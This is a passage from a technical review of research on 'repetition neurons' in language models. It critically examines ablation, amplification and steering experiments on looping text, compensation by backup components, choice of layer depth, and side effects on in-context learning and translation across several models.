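Hiraoka and Inui start the ablation at the onset, which they know from the original run. This makes the comparison fair, because the text before the loop is the same with and without ablation. In practical use, the onset isn't known in advance. The neurons must either stay off all the time, which raises perplexity on every text, or be switched off once a detector finds a loop, by which time the text contains more copies and the loop is harder to escape. The translation study by Wang, Li and colleagues kept its five neurons off throughout.

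Starting the ablation before the loop's onset would test a different claim. Switching the neurons off from token 30, for example, might keep the model from ever writing the first copy of the phrase. This could prevent loops that are hard to stop later, such as those that grow out of a long list. But the ablated text would differ from the original before any loop began, so it would be harder to tell whether the ablation prevented the loop or just led the model to write different text that happened not to loop.

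The count after ablation also depends on how success is defined. Hiraoka and Inui report the number of texts that contain repetition after ablation. Under their rule, a text that leaves one loop and soon enters another would still count as looping, even though the ablation stopped the original loop. The rule could also count some failures as successes. If the ablated model repeats the phrase twice and then stops, the text has fewer than the three occurrences that the rule requires. The rule would also miss soft loops, such as the list of constellations that got stuck on "Volans".

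The count can also miss a new loop that starts late in the text. Doan and colleagues limit their texts to 200 tokens. With a period of 25 tokens, the three occurrences span 60 tokens, so a new loop whose first copy starts after token 141 cannot meet the rule before the text ends. If the original loop began at token 120, the text would count as cured if no new loop started for about 20 tokens. Hiraoka and Inui give no length for their ablated texts. Longer continuations, with separate counts for texts that leave the original loop and texts that never loop again, would make the result easier to interpret.

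### When other components compensate

General disruption can make neurons look more important for loops than they are. Compensation has the opposite effect. When researchers ablate one component, others may take over part of its work or stop opposing it, so that the output changes little. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simple approximation for this:

$$\text{change in score} \approx -\,\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}.$$

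If a component directly adds 1.0 to a token's score and the rest of the model makes up 0.7 of that when the component is removed, the score falls by only 0.3, so the component seems much less important than it was.

Gong and colleagues describe a clear case in GPT-2-small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. Three attention heads help produce that name. Ablating all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating them together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

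Other components could compensate in the same way when repetition neurons are ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten of Pythia-410M's heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, until they had almost stopped by the tenth removal. Looping is a form of copying, so if the neurons that promote it are switched off, components that were suppressing it may do so less, and the loop may continue. This would hide part of the neurons' effect in the 75 texts that kept looping.

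Researchers disagree about how such compensation works. Gong and colleagues treat backups as components that may be inactive until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation comes from components that already oppose the main signal in the intact model. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false judgement. They changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured the response of 81 components that the change could reach. Of these, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of the 68 worked against the main neurons. When the main signal weakened, the opposition from these 52 weakened too, which looks like repair. The choice of components somewhat favours this kind of finding, because they all had output vectors that promote or suppress words for true and false.

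The disagreement matters for finding whatever sustains the remaining loops. If the compensating neurons already oppose the loop in the intact model, researchers could find them by looking for neurons that lower the probability of the next copied token. That search would miss a fully dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in every measurement of the intact model, including Δ and the attribution score.

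When Doan and colleagues ablated more than the top 3% of induction heads, some loops came back. They take this as a sign that only a few heads are responsible, but the rest of the model may have compensated, or removing many heads may have damaged the model and produced new loops. They did find broken outputs when they removed several heads in their classification tasks. Ablating randomly chosen heads also reduced the loops somewhat, so at least part of the drop from ablating the top 3% came from disruption.

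Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, could look for backups directly. It measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components off, and ranks candidates by the growth:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ off} \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ on},$$

where $S$ is the set of main components. In the "Mary" task, this ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

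In the case of loops, $S$ could be the 600 neurons from the driveway example, and the effect could be the change in the probability of the next copied token on a fixed looping text. A neuron that changes this probability by 0.1 percentage points in the intact model but by 6 points once the 600 are off would be a likely backup. Testing every other neuron in Gemma-2B would take almost 590,000 passes per text, compared with a few hundred for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2-small. A version that estimates the effects from gradients takes less compute and did nearly as well, with a score of 0.938, so the search may be feasible for neurons too.

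## Amplifying the neurons to start a loop

Ablation tests whether the repetition neurons are necessary to keep a loop going. It can't show whether they are enough to start one, because every text in that experiment was about to loop anyway. Hiraoka and Inui therefore also raised the activations of the same neurons on texts that don't loop. Theirs is the only one of the three main studies to do this.

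### The experiment and its result

For each of the four models, the steps are:

1. Collect 100 new texts without loops. Each has 210 tokens, of which the first ten are random and the rest greedy.
2. Keep the first 50 tokens and let the model write the rest again, adding 1.0 to the activations of the top $K$ neurons from the 51st token on.
3. Count the texts that now contain a loop and compare the result with that for $K$ random neurons, at different values of $K$, as in the ablation experiment.

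Without amplification, the count of looping texts would be zero. It rises as Hiraoka and Inui amplify more neurons, and it is higher for repetition neurons than for random ones. But amplifying random neurons makes many texts loop too. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that other factors, such as unstable hidden states (the vectors that pass between layers), also contribute to repetition. Amplification also has a strong effect on Gemma-7B, although ablation has less effect on that model. They plot the counts but don't give exact numbers.

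Amplification also damages the models far more than ablation does. Amplifying 500 neurons in Gemma-2B (0.17% of the total) or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B (0.35%) raises perplexity on WikiText-2 above 100. Hiraoka and Inui call the models severely impaired at that point. They give no figures for random neurons.

They interpret the higher perplexity as a sign that repeated tokens have become more probable. More copying would raise perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which rarely repeat themselves, but so would almost any other damage to the model. Measuring perplexity on the second copy of a repeated phrase would be a better check. If the neurons promote copying, amplifying them should make that copy easier to predict, whereas general damage should make it harder.

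### The sink-drain example

Hiraoka and Inui print one amplified text, from Gemma-2B, and call it typical. It is about kitchen design. Before the amplification starts, the model has written that a stainless steel sink drain adds "a touch of class" to a kitchen and that such sinks are durable and easy to clean. It has also written "The", the first word of a new sentence. The two versions then continue as follows:

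| Sentence | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|
| First | The drain adds a touch of class | The same, word for word |
| Second | "It is also very durable and easy to clean." | "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean." |
| Third | "What is a stainless steel sink drain?" | The first sentence again |

From there, the amplified model alternates between its two sentences. The second is an exact copy of a sentence from before the intervention. Hiraoka and Inui point out that the model finishes its current sentence before copying earlier text. They infer that the neurons make the model more likely to copy what it has already written, rather than just to produce tokens that are easy to repeat.

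The example fits that reading. The loop is about 31 tokens long, counting each word and full stop as one token, whereas a model that merely favoured certain tokens would more likely repeat a word or short phrase. However, this text was already close to looping, since even without amplification the model closely paraphrases its two previous sentences. As in the driveway example, the versions diverge at a single token ("Stainless" instead of "It"), so a small change in probability may have been enough to start the loop. Hiraoka and Inui don't say how many neurons they amplified here.

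They also print no text produced by amplifying random neurons. It would help to know how often the repeated phrase in each kind of loop comes from the text before token 51. If amplifying random neurons leads to the same kind of copying, we can learn little from the sink-drain text about repetition neurons in particular.

### Do other disturbances also cause loops?

Some of the loops in the random control may not be caused by damage to the model. Mahaut and Franzon found loops in 82% of Pythia-1.4B's continuations under greedy decoding, and this experiment used 100 texts that happened not to loop. Any intervention that changes a word produces a new continuation, which may loop at the usual rate. If 60% of a model's greedy texts loop within 210 tokens, an intervention that changed every text without favouring repetition could produce up to about 60 loops among the 100.

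*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a procedure that could measure this effect. The study is about pruned models, which have had weights removed to save computation, but it first examines loops in an unpruned model. The researchers generated 1,000 texts, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives to which the model also gave a high probability, and let it continue. They conclude that this small change can often keep a model from entering a loop. Making the same replacement at token 51 of loop-free texts would show how many loops come from a change of wording alone.

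Steering experiments show that damage can also cause loops. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal vectors while it writes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tried to switch Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B from English to Chinese. The steering did not target repetition, but extreme settings often made the models collapse into loops. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes the same problem when steering a model's reasoning strategies. Strengths above 15 frequently led to repetitive output for most of the directions tried, so the researchers lowered the strength step by step until the repetition stopped.

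Even steering a model away from repetition can cause repetition. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. At lower strengths, steering reduced repetition and slightly improved the text, but at higher strengths, quality fell and repetition increased again.

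The last layer was especially fragile in both models in *Steering the Language Axis*. Repetition neurons are most common in the last layer, while only about 28 of the 500 random control neurons in Gemma-2B would be there. If Gemma-2B's last layer is equally fragile, amplifying repetition neurons may cause more loops than amplifying random ones partly because more of them are in that layer.

But damaging a model doesn't always make it loop. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with vectors for emotions such as calm and hostility. Strong steering made Gemma-3 1B repetitive but made LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the models Hiraoka and Inui used, incoherent. A tenfold increase in strength raised LLaMA's perplexity from 14.9 to 1,869.8 but lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B's from 60.5 to 19.6, presumably because looping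 text is easy to predict.

Two studies of features provide evidence for a more specific effect. A feature is a fixed direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations at each token as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identifies repetition features much as Δ identifies neurons, by how much their activation increases between the first and last occurrence of a repeated token. Amplifying a repetition feature on non-repetitive samples increased repetition, and suppressing it on samples prone to repetition made them less repetitive. The same features were also active when repetition was appropriate, such as when the model restated a user's question. This fits the idea that they promote copying in general.

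Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, amplified features in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the strength at 1.5 to 2 times a feature's original activation to keep the models from collapsing. They report that amplifying repetition features increased repetition, while amplifying other features at the same strength did not. This contrast is partly true by definition, because they had classified a feature as a repetition feature if amplifying it produced sufficiently repetitive text.

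### What adding 1.0 does

If $S$ is the set of amplified neurons in a plain MLP block, adding 1.0 to each activation changes the block's output by

$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i,$$

the sum of their output vectors, which is the same at every token. Amplification in a plain block is therefore a form of steering.

The length of this sum depends on the directions of the neurons' output vectors as well as their number. The sum of 100 vectors of equal length is 100 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated. Repetition neurons with similar output vectors would therefore disturb the model more than the same number of random neurons, even if that shared direction had nothing to do with copying.

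Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-3B have gated blocks, where the change is

$$\sum_{i \in S} b_i v_i.$$

In these models, the change varies with the input because each $b_i$ does. A neuron might support loops because its $b_i$ is usually positive in repeating text. In ordinary text, its $b_i$ may be negative, and amplifying the neuron could then work against a loop. The experiment therefore doesn't push these models steadily towards repetition.

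The amount is also not scaled to each neuron's normal range. The next table uses the three invented neurons again. The last column gives the dose on the scale from Ahmad and colleagues, where −1 is the neuron's mean activation before the onset and +1 is its mean afterward. Adding 1.0 to the mean before the onset gives a dose of $2/\Delta - 1$.

| Neuron | Mean before | Natural rise (Δ) | 1.0 ÷ Δ | Dose λ |
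|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| C | 1.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 39 |

All three neurons end up well above the level they usually reach in a loop, and the one with the smallest Δ overshoots the most. Since only a few neurons have a very high Δ, most of those added as $K$ grows probably overshoot by a lot. Amplifying several hundred neurons may put the model in a state that never occurs in a natural loop, so the loops it produces may start differently from natural ones.

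Random neurons are affected even more, because most of them probably have an average rise close to zero. This may explain why the random control matters so much more here than in the ablation experiment. Setting a nearly inactive neuron to zero changes almost nothing, whereas adding 1.0 changes its activation as much as any other neuron's.

### A better-matched test

One way to scale the intervention to each neuron is to multiply instead of add, as Lazaridis and colleagues did with Gemma 4. To reduce loops in the smallest model, they tripled one neuron's output and multiplied another's by −0.8. Multiplying makes the change proportional to the neuron's activation, and a positive factor preserves the sign of the neuron's contribution in a gated block. But multiplying has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero.

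To start a loop, it is more natural to add a multiple of each neuron's own Δ than a fixed 1.0. Adding exactly Δ raises a neuron from its average before the onset to its average in a loop. If this makes ordinary text loop, it is much stronger evidence of a causal role than a loop started by adding 1.0. Several multiples need to be tested because the effect may not grow steadily with the amount added. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows mathematically that a stronger push can sometimes have less effect, and confirms its predictions in eleven language models.

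The random control needs matching too. Lazaridis and colleagues compared each of their edits with five random ones that used the same layer, the same operation and the same number of units. The chosen edits clearly outperformed the random ones in E4B, but not in 26B or in E2B when it reasoned before answering. This matching removes differences due to depth, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen and random edits damage the model equally.

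*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) shows how far apart size and damage can be. The study steered a model against a direction associated with instructed fabrication and compared the result with six random directions. Perplexity on WikiText-2 changed as follows:

| Steering strength | Fabrication direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.23 | 4.86–4.90 |
| −1.0 | 7.28 | 5.12–5.21 |
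| −1.5 | 13.85 | 5.67–5.85 |

The random directions did less damage at 1.5 than the fabrication direction did at 1.0. If repetition neurons behave similarly, adding 1.0 to the same number of random neurons is too weak a control, and part of the repetition neurons' apparent advantage comes from doing more damage.

A fairer experiment would run as follows:

1. Add 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times Δ to each repetition neuron. At each dose, count the loops and measure perplexity on ordinary articles.
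2. Draw several random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.
3. Give each random neuron a dose proportional to the usual spread of its activation, since its Δ may be zero or negative.
4. Adjust the random doses until perplexity matches that of the repetition neurons.
5. Compare the number of loops at equal perplexity.

Suppose that amplifying the repetition neurons and amplifying random sets of neurons both raise perplexity from 12 to 15. If the repetition neurons make 30 of 100 texts loop and the random sets make about 28 loop, general disturbance explains nearly all of the looping. If the random sets make only 5 loop, the effect is mostly specific to the repetition neurons.

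The comparison also works in reverse, by matching the number of loops and comparing perplexity. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) takes this approach to steering methods, calibrating them to express a concept equally strongly before comparing how much they harm the text.

Hiraoka and Inui keep the amplification on until the end of the text, so it also supports every later copy. A further experiment could separate starting a loop from sustaining it by removing the amplification after the second copy. If the loop continued, the neurons would have been enough to start it, and the repeated text would be sustaining it in the way Xu and colleagues describe.

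## Choosing which depth to ablate

Hiraoka and Inui ablated a model's highest-ranked repetition neurons together, regardless of depth. Doan and colleagues ablated them one depth at a time, mainly in LLaMA-3.1-8B, then counted the remaining loops and measured how much worse the model became at other tasks. They recommend ablating repetition neurons in the middle layers, because this reduces loops with little damage, whereas ablating those in late layers badly impairs in-context learning.

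### The three bands

Doan and colleagues define three bands by relative depth: early (0 to 0.2), middle (0.4 to 0.6) and late (0.8 to 1.0). In LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, these are roughly layers 1–6, 13–19 and 26–32. They did not test layers 7–12 or 20–25. The best layers for intervention could be in these gaps, since the edits Lazaridis and colleagues selected in Gemma 4 came from a range of depths that overlaps both.

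It is also slightly unclear whether the late band includes the last layer, where Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons. The written definition requires a relative depth below 1.0, which excludes the last layer if layers are numbered from 1 to 32 but includes it if numbering starts at 0.

Within each band, Doan and colleagues set the activations of up to 250 neurons with the highest Δ to zero, or about 0.3% of the total. High-Δ neurons are concentrated in the deeper layers, so the 250 from the early or middle band probably have lower Δ than those from the late band. A smaller effect in the middle band could therefore come from lower Δ rather than from depth. Comparing neurons with similar Δ at each depth would separate the two explanations.

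### Loops removed at each depth

Doan and colleagues repeated Hiraoka and Inui's loop test, ablating one group of components at a time. Ablating late repetition neurons reduced the number of looping texts by up to 40%, the best result among the settings they tried. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 31% to 50%.

Ablating middle neurons also reduced loops. Doan and colleagues call the reduction substantial but show it only in a plot, without giving a number. Their advice depends on how large the reduction is. If ablating middle neurons stops 30 of the 100 loops, it is nearly as useful as ablating late ones. If it stops only 8, the gain may be no larger than that from a random disturbance, and it matters less that ablating them does little harm.

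Ablating induction heads also reduced loops, most sharply at the top 3% (31 heads). Because ablating random heads had some effect too, Doan and colleagues conclude that heads are hard to use for fine control.

Some of the loops that disappeared after head ablation may have turned into paraphrase. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that ablating token induction heads, which copy text word for word, makes models such as Llama-2-7B paraphrase text they would otherwise copy exactly. Since the loop rule detects only exact copies, a model that kept restating one sentence in new words would count as no longer looping.

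### The cost in pattern tasks

To measure in-context learning, Doan and colleagues used five tasks adapted from earlier work by Crosbie and Shutova (2025), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. The model has to answer "Foo" for items with these patterns and "Bar" for items without them:

- **Repetition:** a pair of letters occurs twice, as in XHXH.
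- **Recursion:** the last letter repeats, as in VDDD.
- **Centre-embedding:** the letters mirror each other, as in XBVBX.
- **WordSeq 1:** a fruit comes before an animal, as in "grape shark".
- **WordSeq 2:** a vegetable comes before a vehicle, as in "pumpkin scooter".

They report recall, the share of items in a class that the model labels correctly, separately for patterned and unpatterned items. The table shows how ablating 250 neurons changed recall when the prompt contained ten examples. Half the items in each task have the pattern, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall.

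| Task | Middle: patterned | Middle: unpatterned | Middle: accuracy | Late: patterned | Late: unpatterned | Late: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.04 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.43 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Recursion | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.56 | +0.25 | −0.16 |
| Centre-embedding | −0.07 | +0.07 | 0.00 | −0.68 | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| WordSeq 1 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.38 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
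| WordSeq 2 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.59 | +0.21 | −0.19 |

Late ablation lowered recall on patterned items by 0.38 to 0.68. Middle ablation lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.07, about as little as ablating 31 random heads (0.00 to 0.05). Early ablation changed it by less than 0.02.

But part of the late loss is a change in which label the model prefers. When the correct answer is "Foo", the ablated model gives it less often, and when the correct answer is "Bar", it gives it more often. Doan and colleagues suggest that without these neurons the model is less biased towards detecting repetition and so gets better at recognising unpatterned items. That fits the second change, but a model that always answered "Bar" would have perfect recall on unpatterned items, and the accuracy column shows that the ablated model became worse at telling the two kinds apart.

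The intact model seems to have been biased towards "Foo". In centre-embedding, late ablation raised recall on unpatterned items by 0.43, so the intact model must have got at least 43% of them wrong. The prompts may have encouraged this bias. Doan and colleagues write that they kept the classes evenly distributed among the examples, but four of the five labels in the prompt they print for the repetition task are "Foo". A neuron that makes the model copy a frequent label from the prompt would raise recall on patterned items without detecting any pattern.

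Late neurons also seem to do more than recognise repeated tokens. Ablating them lowered accuracy more in the two word tasks than in the three letter tasks, even though an example like "grape shark" contains no repetition and its only pattern is in the categories of the words.

Ablating induction heads changed the labels even more. Ablating the top 3% lowered recall on patterned items by 0.75 to 0.77 in the letter tasks and by 0.53 and 0.63 in the word tasks. In the text, Doan and colleagues attribute these falls to ablating three heads, but their appendix lists nearly the same figures under 3%, which is 31 heads. Ablating only the top 1%, about ten heads, changed recall on patterned letter strings by at most 0.05 but lowered recall on unpatterned ones by 0.38 to 0.47. Measuring recall only on patterned items would therefore miss most of the effect of ablating ten heads.

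The results of ablating heads are also closer to earlier work when measured by accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova found that ablating a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance. For the 31 heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the falls in recall correspond to a loss of 19 to 31 percentage points of accuracy. The models and exact tasks differ, but a fall of 0.77 in one class's recall greatly overstates the damage.

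Removing neurons that promote copying doesn't always harm in-context learning. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) studied cases where models copy an answer from the examples instead of working out the rule. It used integrated gradients on an artificial task to find neurons that favour copying over generalising. Removing them consistently improved performance on a range of in-context learning tasks. These neurons may be quite different from those with a high Δ. The damage from late ablation could therefore come from other functions of the high-Δ neurons, and a more selective ranking might avoid some of it.

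### Sentiment and translation

Doan and colleagues also tested two more ordinary tasks. The first was to classify 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. With five examples in the prompt, late ablation lowered the F1 score of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 0.889 to 0.857, while ablating random late neurons raised it to 0.901 and middle ablation raised it to 0.896. With no examples, late ablation barely changed the score, from 0.891 to 0.894. On this task, the late repetition neurons seem to matter mainly when the prompt contains examples.

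The second task was translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese, with either zero or five examples in the prompt, giving six results per model. Doan and colleagues report the changes in BLEU and in BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation's meaning with that of a reference translation. The last two columns show how many of the six BERTScore changes were negative.

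| Model | BLEU change, middle | BLEU change, late | BERTScore falls, middle | BERTScore falls, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.8 to +0.2 | −12.0 to −3.6 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 to +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.9 | 3 | 2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | −0.5 to +1.7 | −0.8 to +0.9 | 0 | 3 |

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, late ablation clearly damaged translation, while middle ablation hardly affected it. The damage is not limited to learning from examples, since the loss for Czech and German was larger with no examples (12.0 and 6.7 points) than with five (4.0 and 3.6). For Chinese, the loss was smaller with no examples (5.8 points) than with five (8.2).

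In the other two models, late ablation never lowered the score by more than 0.8 BLEU, and in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the score by as much as 2.9. The translation results therefore give little reason to prefer the middle layers in either model. Doan and colleagues write that late ablation "collapses performance entirely", but this describes LLaMA-3.1-8B at most. They report only changes in BLEU, so even for that model a reader cannot tell what share of the original score was lost.

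Their summary of the BERTScore results also doesn't match their appendix. They write that the score fell in 17 of 18 late experiments and 3 of 18 middle ones, but the appendix tables show falls in 11 late and 6 middle experiments. Most of these falls are tiny, and all those larger than 0.003 come from late ablation in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the corrected counts weaken the claim that the difference holds in all three models.

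Doan and colleagues also say that middle ablation reduces unwanted repetition in the translations. The only measure of variety in their translation tables is Distinct-2, the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. "The cat sat on the cat" has five pairs, of which four are different, so it scores 0.8. If ablation reduced repetition, the score should rise. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, middle ablation lowered it by 0.003 to 0.005 in all six results. Late ablation lowered it by 0.010 to 0.070, which suggests switching off late repetition neurons may even have made the translations more repetitive. Distinct-2 also tends to fall as text gets longer, so a count of looping translations would be a better test.

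### Is the middle the best place?

The evidence from LLaMA-3.1-8B supports part of the advice, since ablating 250 middle neurons does much less harm than ablating 250 late ones on the pattern tasks and in translation. It is less clear that middle neurons offer the best trade-off, because Doan and colleagues compare equal numbers of neurons rather than equal reductions in loops. They chose 250 because that number had the largest effect on the pattern tasks, so they compare the bands at the point where late ablation does the most damage.

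A fair comparison of the bands would ablate more neurons in each until the same number of loops stopped, then measure the side effects. Suppose that ablating 250 middle neurons stops 20 of the 100 loops and lowers recall by 0.04. If ablating 40 late neurons also stopped 20 loops but lowered recall by only 0.03, the late band would be the better choice, even though ablating 250 neurons there does severe damage. The test should also include the two untested stretches of layers.

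The side effects also need wider testing. Doan and colleagues measured the effects of ablation on one-token labels, film reviews and translations, but not on perplexity or the quality of long, open-ended text, where loops are most common. Ablating neurons in the middle layers could preserve accuracy on the labels "Foo" and "Bar" and still make an essay worse.

### What this means for detect-then-copy

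The detect-then-copy hypothesis predicts damage from late ablation, although Doan and colleagues see that damage as evidence against it. A model that has recognised XHXH as patterned still has to produce "Foo". If late neurons do the copying, switching them off would lower recall even though the detection worked.

The small effect of ablating middle neurons is better evidence against the hypothesis, because a model without its detectors should also fail. But the 250 ablated neurons are a small part of the roughly 100,000 in the middle band, and others may also detect the pattern. Doan and colleagues suggest that later layers can compensate for the middle neurons, and that early detectors matter less when the prompt is already full of patterns.

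In their conclusion, they keep the labels "detectors" and "replicators" but add that only the late neurons are critical for recognising patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the labels, since it makes the replicators essential for recognition and the detectors nearly dispensable.

Swapping the labels would help to separate recognition from copying. If patterned items were labelled "Bar" and late ablation still lowered recall on them, the late neurons would probably help the model recognise patterns. If late ablation instead lowered recall on the unpatterned items, now labelled "Foo", the neurons would merely favour that answer.

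### Ablating heads and neurons together

Doan and colleagues tested their proposed sequence from induction heads to repetition neurons by ablating the top 3% of induction heads together with the top 250 late neurons. Recall on patterned items fell by more than 0.90 in three of the five tasks, and by up to 0.96. Recall hardly changed when they ablated random heads and neurons instead. They take the larger loss from the joint ablation as a sign of a cascade from heads to neurons.

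In a strict cascade, the late neurons only act on what these heads supply, so ablating the heads already removes everything the neurons contribute. Ablating the neurons as well should make little difference. If the two groups work independently, ablating both should cause a larger loss than ablating either alone.

The recursion task shows the difference. Ablating the heads lowered recall by 0.77 and ablating the late neurons lowered it by 0.56. Suppose the intact model had a recall of 0.97. The heads' removal would leave 0.20 and the neurons' removal 0.41, so each group's removal would keep about 21% and 42% of the original recall. The two predictions for ablating both are:

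| Relation between heads and neurons | Recall left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons depend entirely on these heads | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Each has a separate, proportional effect | 0.97 × 0.21 × 0.42 ≈ 0.09 | 0.88 |

The reported losses of more than 0.90 are closer to the second prediction. They do not rule out a looser cascade, because the other 993 heads may also activate the neurons. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* gives some reason to expect this. It found that learning from examples in 12 models depended mainly on function-vector heads, which compute a representation of the task, and less on induction heads. The extra loss could also arise because zeroing the neurons removes more than their response to the pattern.

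Ablating the late neurons and induction heads together also cannot show whether one group acts on the other, because the output is the same whichever group depends on the other, or if neither does. Finding out requires recording the late neurons' activations with the induction heads switched off.

Doan and colleagues also conclude that induction heads play the dominant role, because ablating them did more damage than ablating neurons. But they ablated 3% of the heads and only 0.05% of the neurons, so the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of component matters more.

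## Checking whether the findings hold in other models

The three core studies tested nine models of ordinary text, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In the table, the number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. LLaMA2-13B appears twice because two groups tested it with different rankings.

| Model | Language of the loops | Ranking | Where the top neurons sit | Loops after ablation | Loops after amplification | Study |
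|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | English | Δ | Last layer, smaller peak in the middle | Up to 35% fewer with the best settings | More | Hiraoka and Inui |
| Gemma-7B | English | Δ | Mainly the last layer | Smaller fall than in Gemma-2B | Many more | Hiraoka and Inui |
| Pythia-2.8B | English | Δ | Last layer, smaller peaks earlier | Fewer | More | Hiraoka and Inui |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | English | Δ | Last layer, smaller peaks earlier | Fewer | More | Hiraoka and Inui |
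| LLM-jp-3-1.8B | Japanese | Δ | Last layer, smaller peak in the middle | Fewer | More | Hiraoka and Inui |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Not stated | Δ | Deeper layers | Up to 40% fewer | Not tested | Doan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not stated | Δ | Plot only | Plot only | Not tested | Doan and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | Not stated | Δ | Plot only | Plot only | Not tested | Doan and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | English, German, Chinese | Attribution | Layers 8 to 17 of 32 | About 22% fewer | Not tested | Wang, Li and colleagues |
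| LLaMA2-13B | English, German, Chinese | Attribution | Not given | No overall change | Not tested | Wang, Li and colleagues |

Checking the findings in a new model means testing three separate claims: that the model has repetition neurons, that ablating them reduces loops, and that the reduction is large. The first claim has the most evidence and the third has the least.

Ranking a new model's neurons by Δ will always produce a top 1,000, whether or not those neurons have anything to do with loops, so a ranking alone doesn't show that the model has repetition neurons. A stricter test would rank the neurons separately on two halves of the looping texts and count how many reach the top of both lists. For comparison, two random sets of 1,475 neurons in Gemma-2B would share about seven. Hiraoka and Inui report which layers the top neurons are in for different samples, but not how many of the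 top neurons those samples share.

The positions of the neurons also depend on the method. The five neurons that Wang, Li and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B are in layers 8, 9, 11, 16 and 17, counting from 1. None is near the end of the model, where the neurons with the highest Δ are most common in other models. Five neurons are too few to show how repetition neurons are distributed across layers, but they don't support the idea that these neurons belong in the last layer.

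Ablation reduced loops in most of the models with published results. The reduction ranged from none in LLaMA2-13B to 40% in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Do the neurons matter less in larger models?

Hiraoka and Inui tested the effect of size by comparing Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B. In Gemma-7B, the neurons with the highest Δ are mainly in the last layer, and ablating them removes fewer loops than in Gemma-2B. Amplifying them still has a strong effect. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the nature of repetition neurons depends on a model's size rather than its architecture, but two models are limited evidence for this.

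The difference in ablation's effect between the two models could be partly due to chance. If ablation stopped 25 of 100 loops in one model and 15 of 100 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 21 texts. The real counts appear only in a plot.

Hiraoka and Inui write that the weaker effect agrees with the translation study, in which Wang, Li and colleagues repeated their experiments on LLaMA2-13B. The next table gives approximate numbers of looping translations, calculated from the reported ratios and test set sizes. It includes results for ablating repetition neurons and, for comparison, doubling the activations of neurons chosen for their contribution to correct translation. "Own" neurons come from one translation direction, and "shared" neurons appear in the lists for different directions.

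| Direction | Unchanged model | Own repetition neurons off | Shared repetition neurons off | Own translation neurons doubled | Shared translation neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| English to German | 29 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 28 |
| Chinese to English | 152 | 146 | 153 | 133 | 98 |
| English to Chinese | 11 | 10 | 17 | 11 | 17 |
| Total | 194 | 181 | 195 | 168 | 144 |

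Ablating the shared repetition neurons removed about 61 of 276 loops in LLaMA2-7B but did not change the total in LLaMA2-13B. This is hard to see from the reported percentages, which include a 100% reduction from German to English (two loops) and a 55.56% increase from English to Chinese (about six loops). The six added loops could all come from one sentence, because the test set repeats each English sentence six times.

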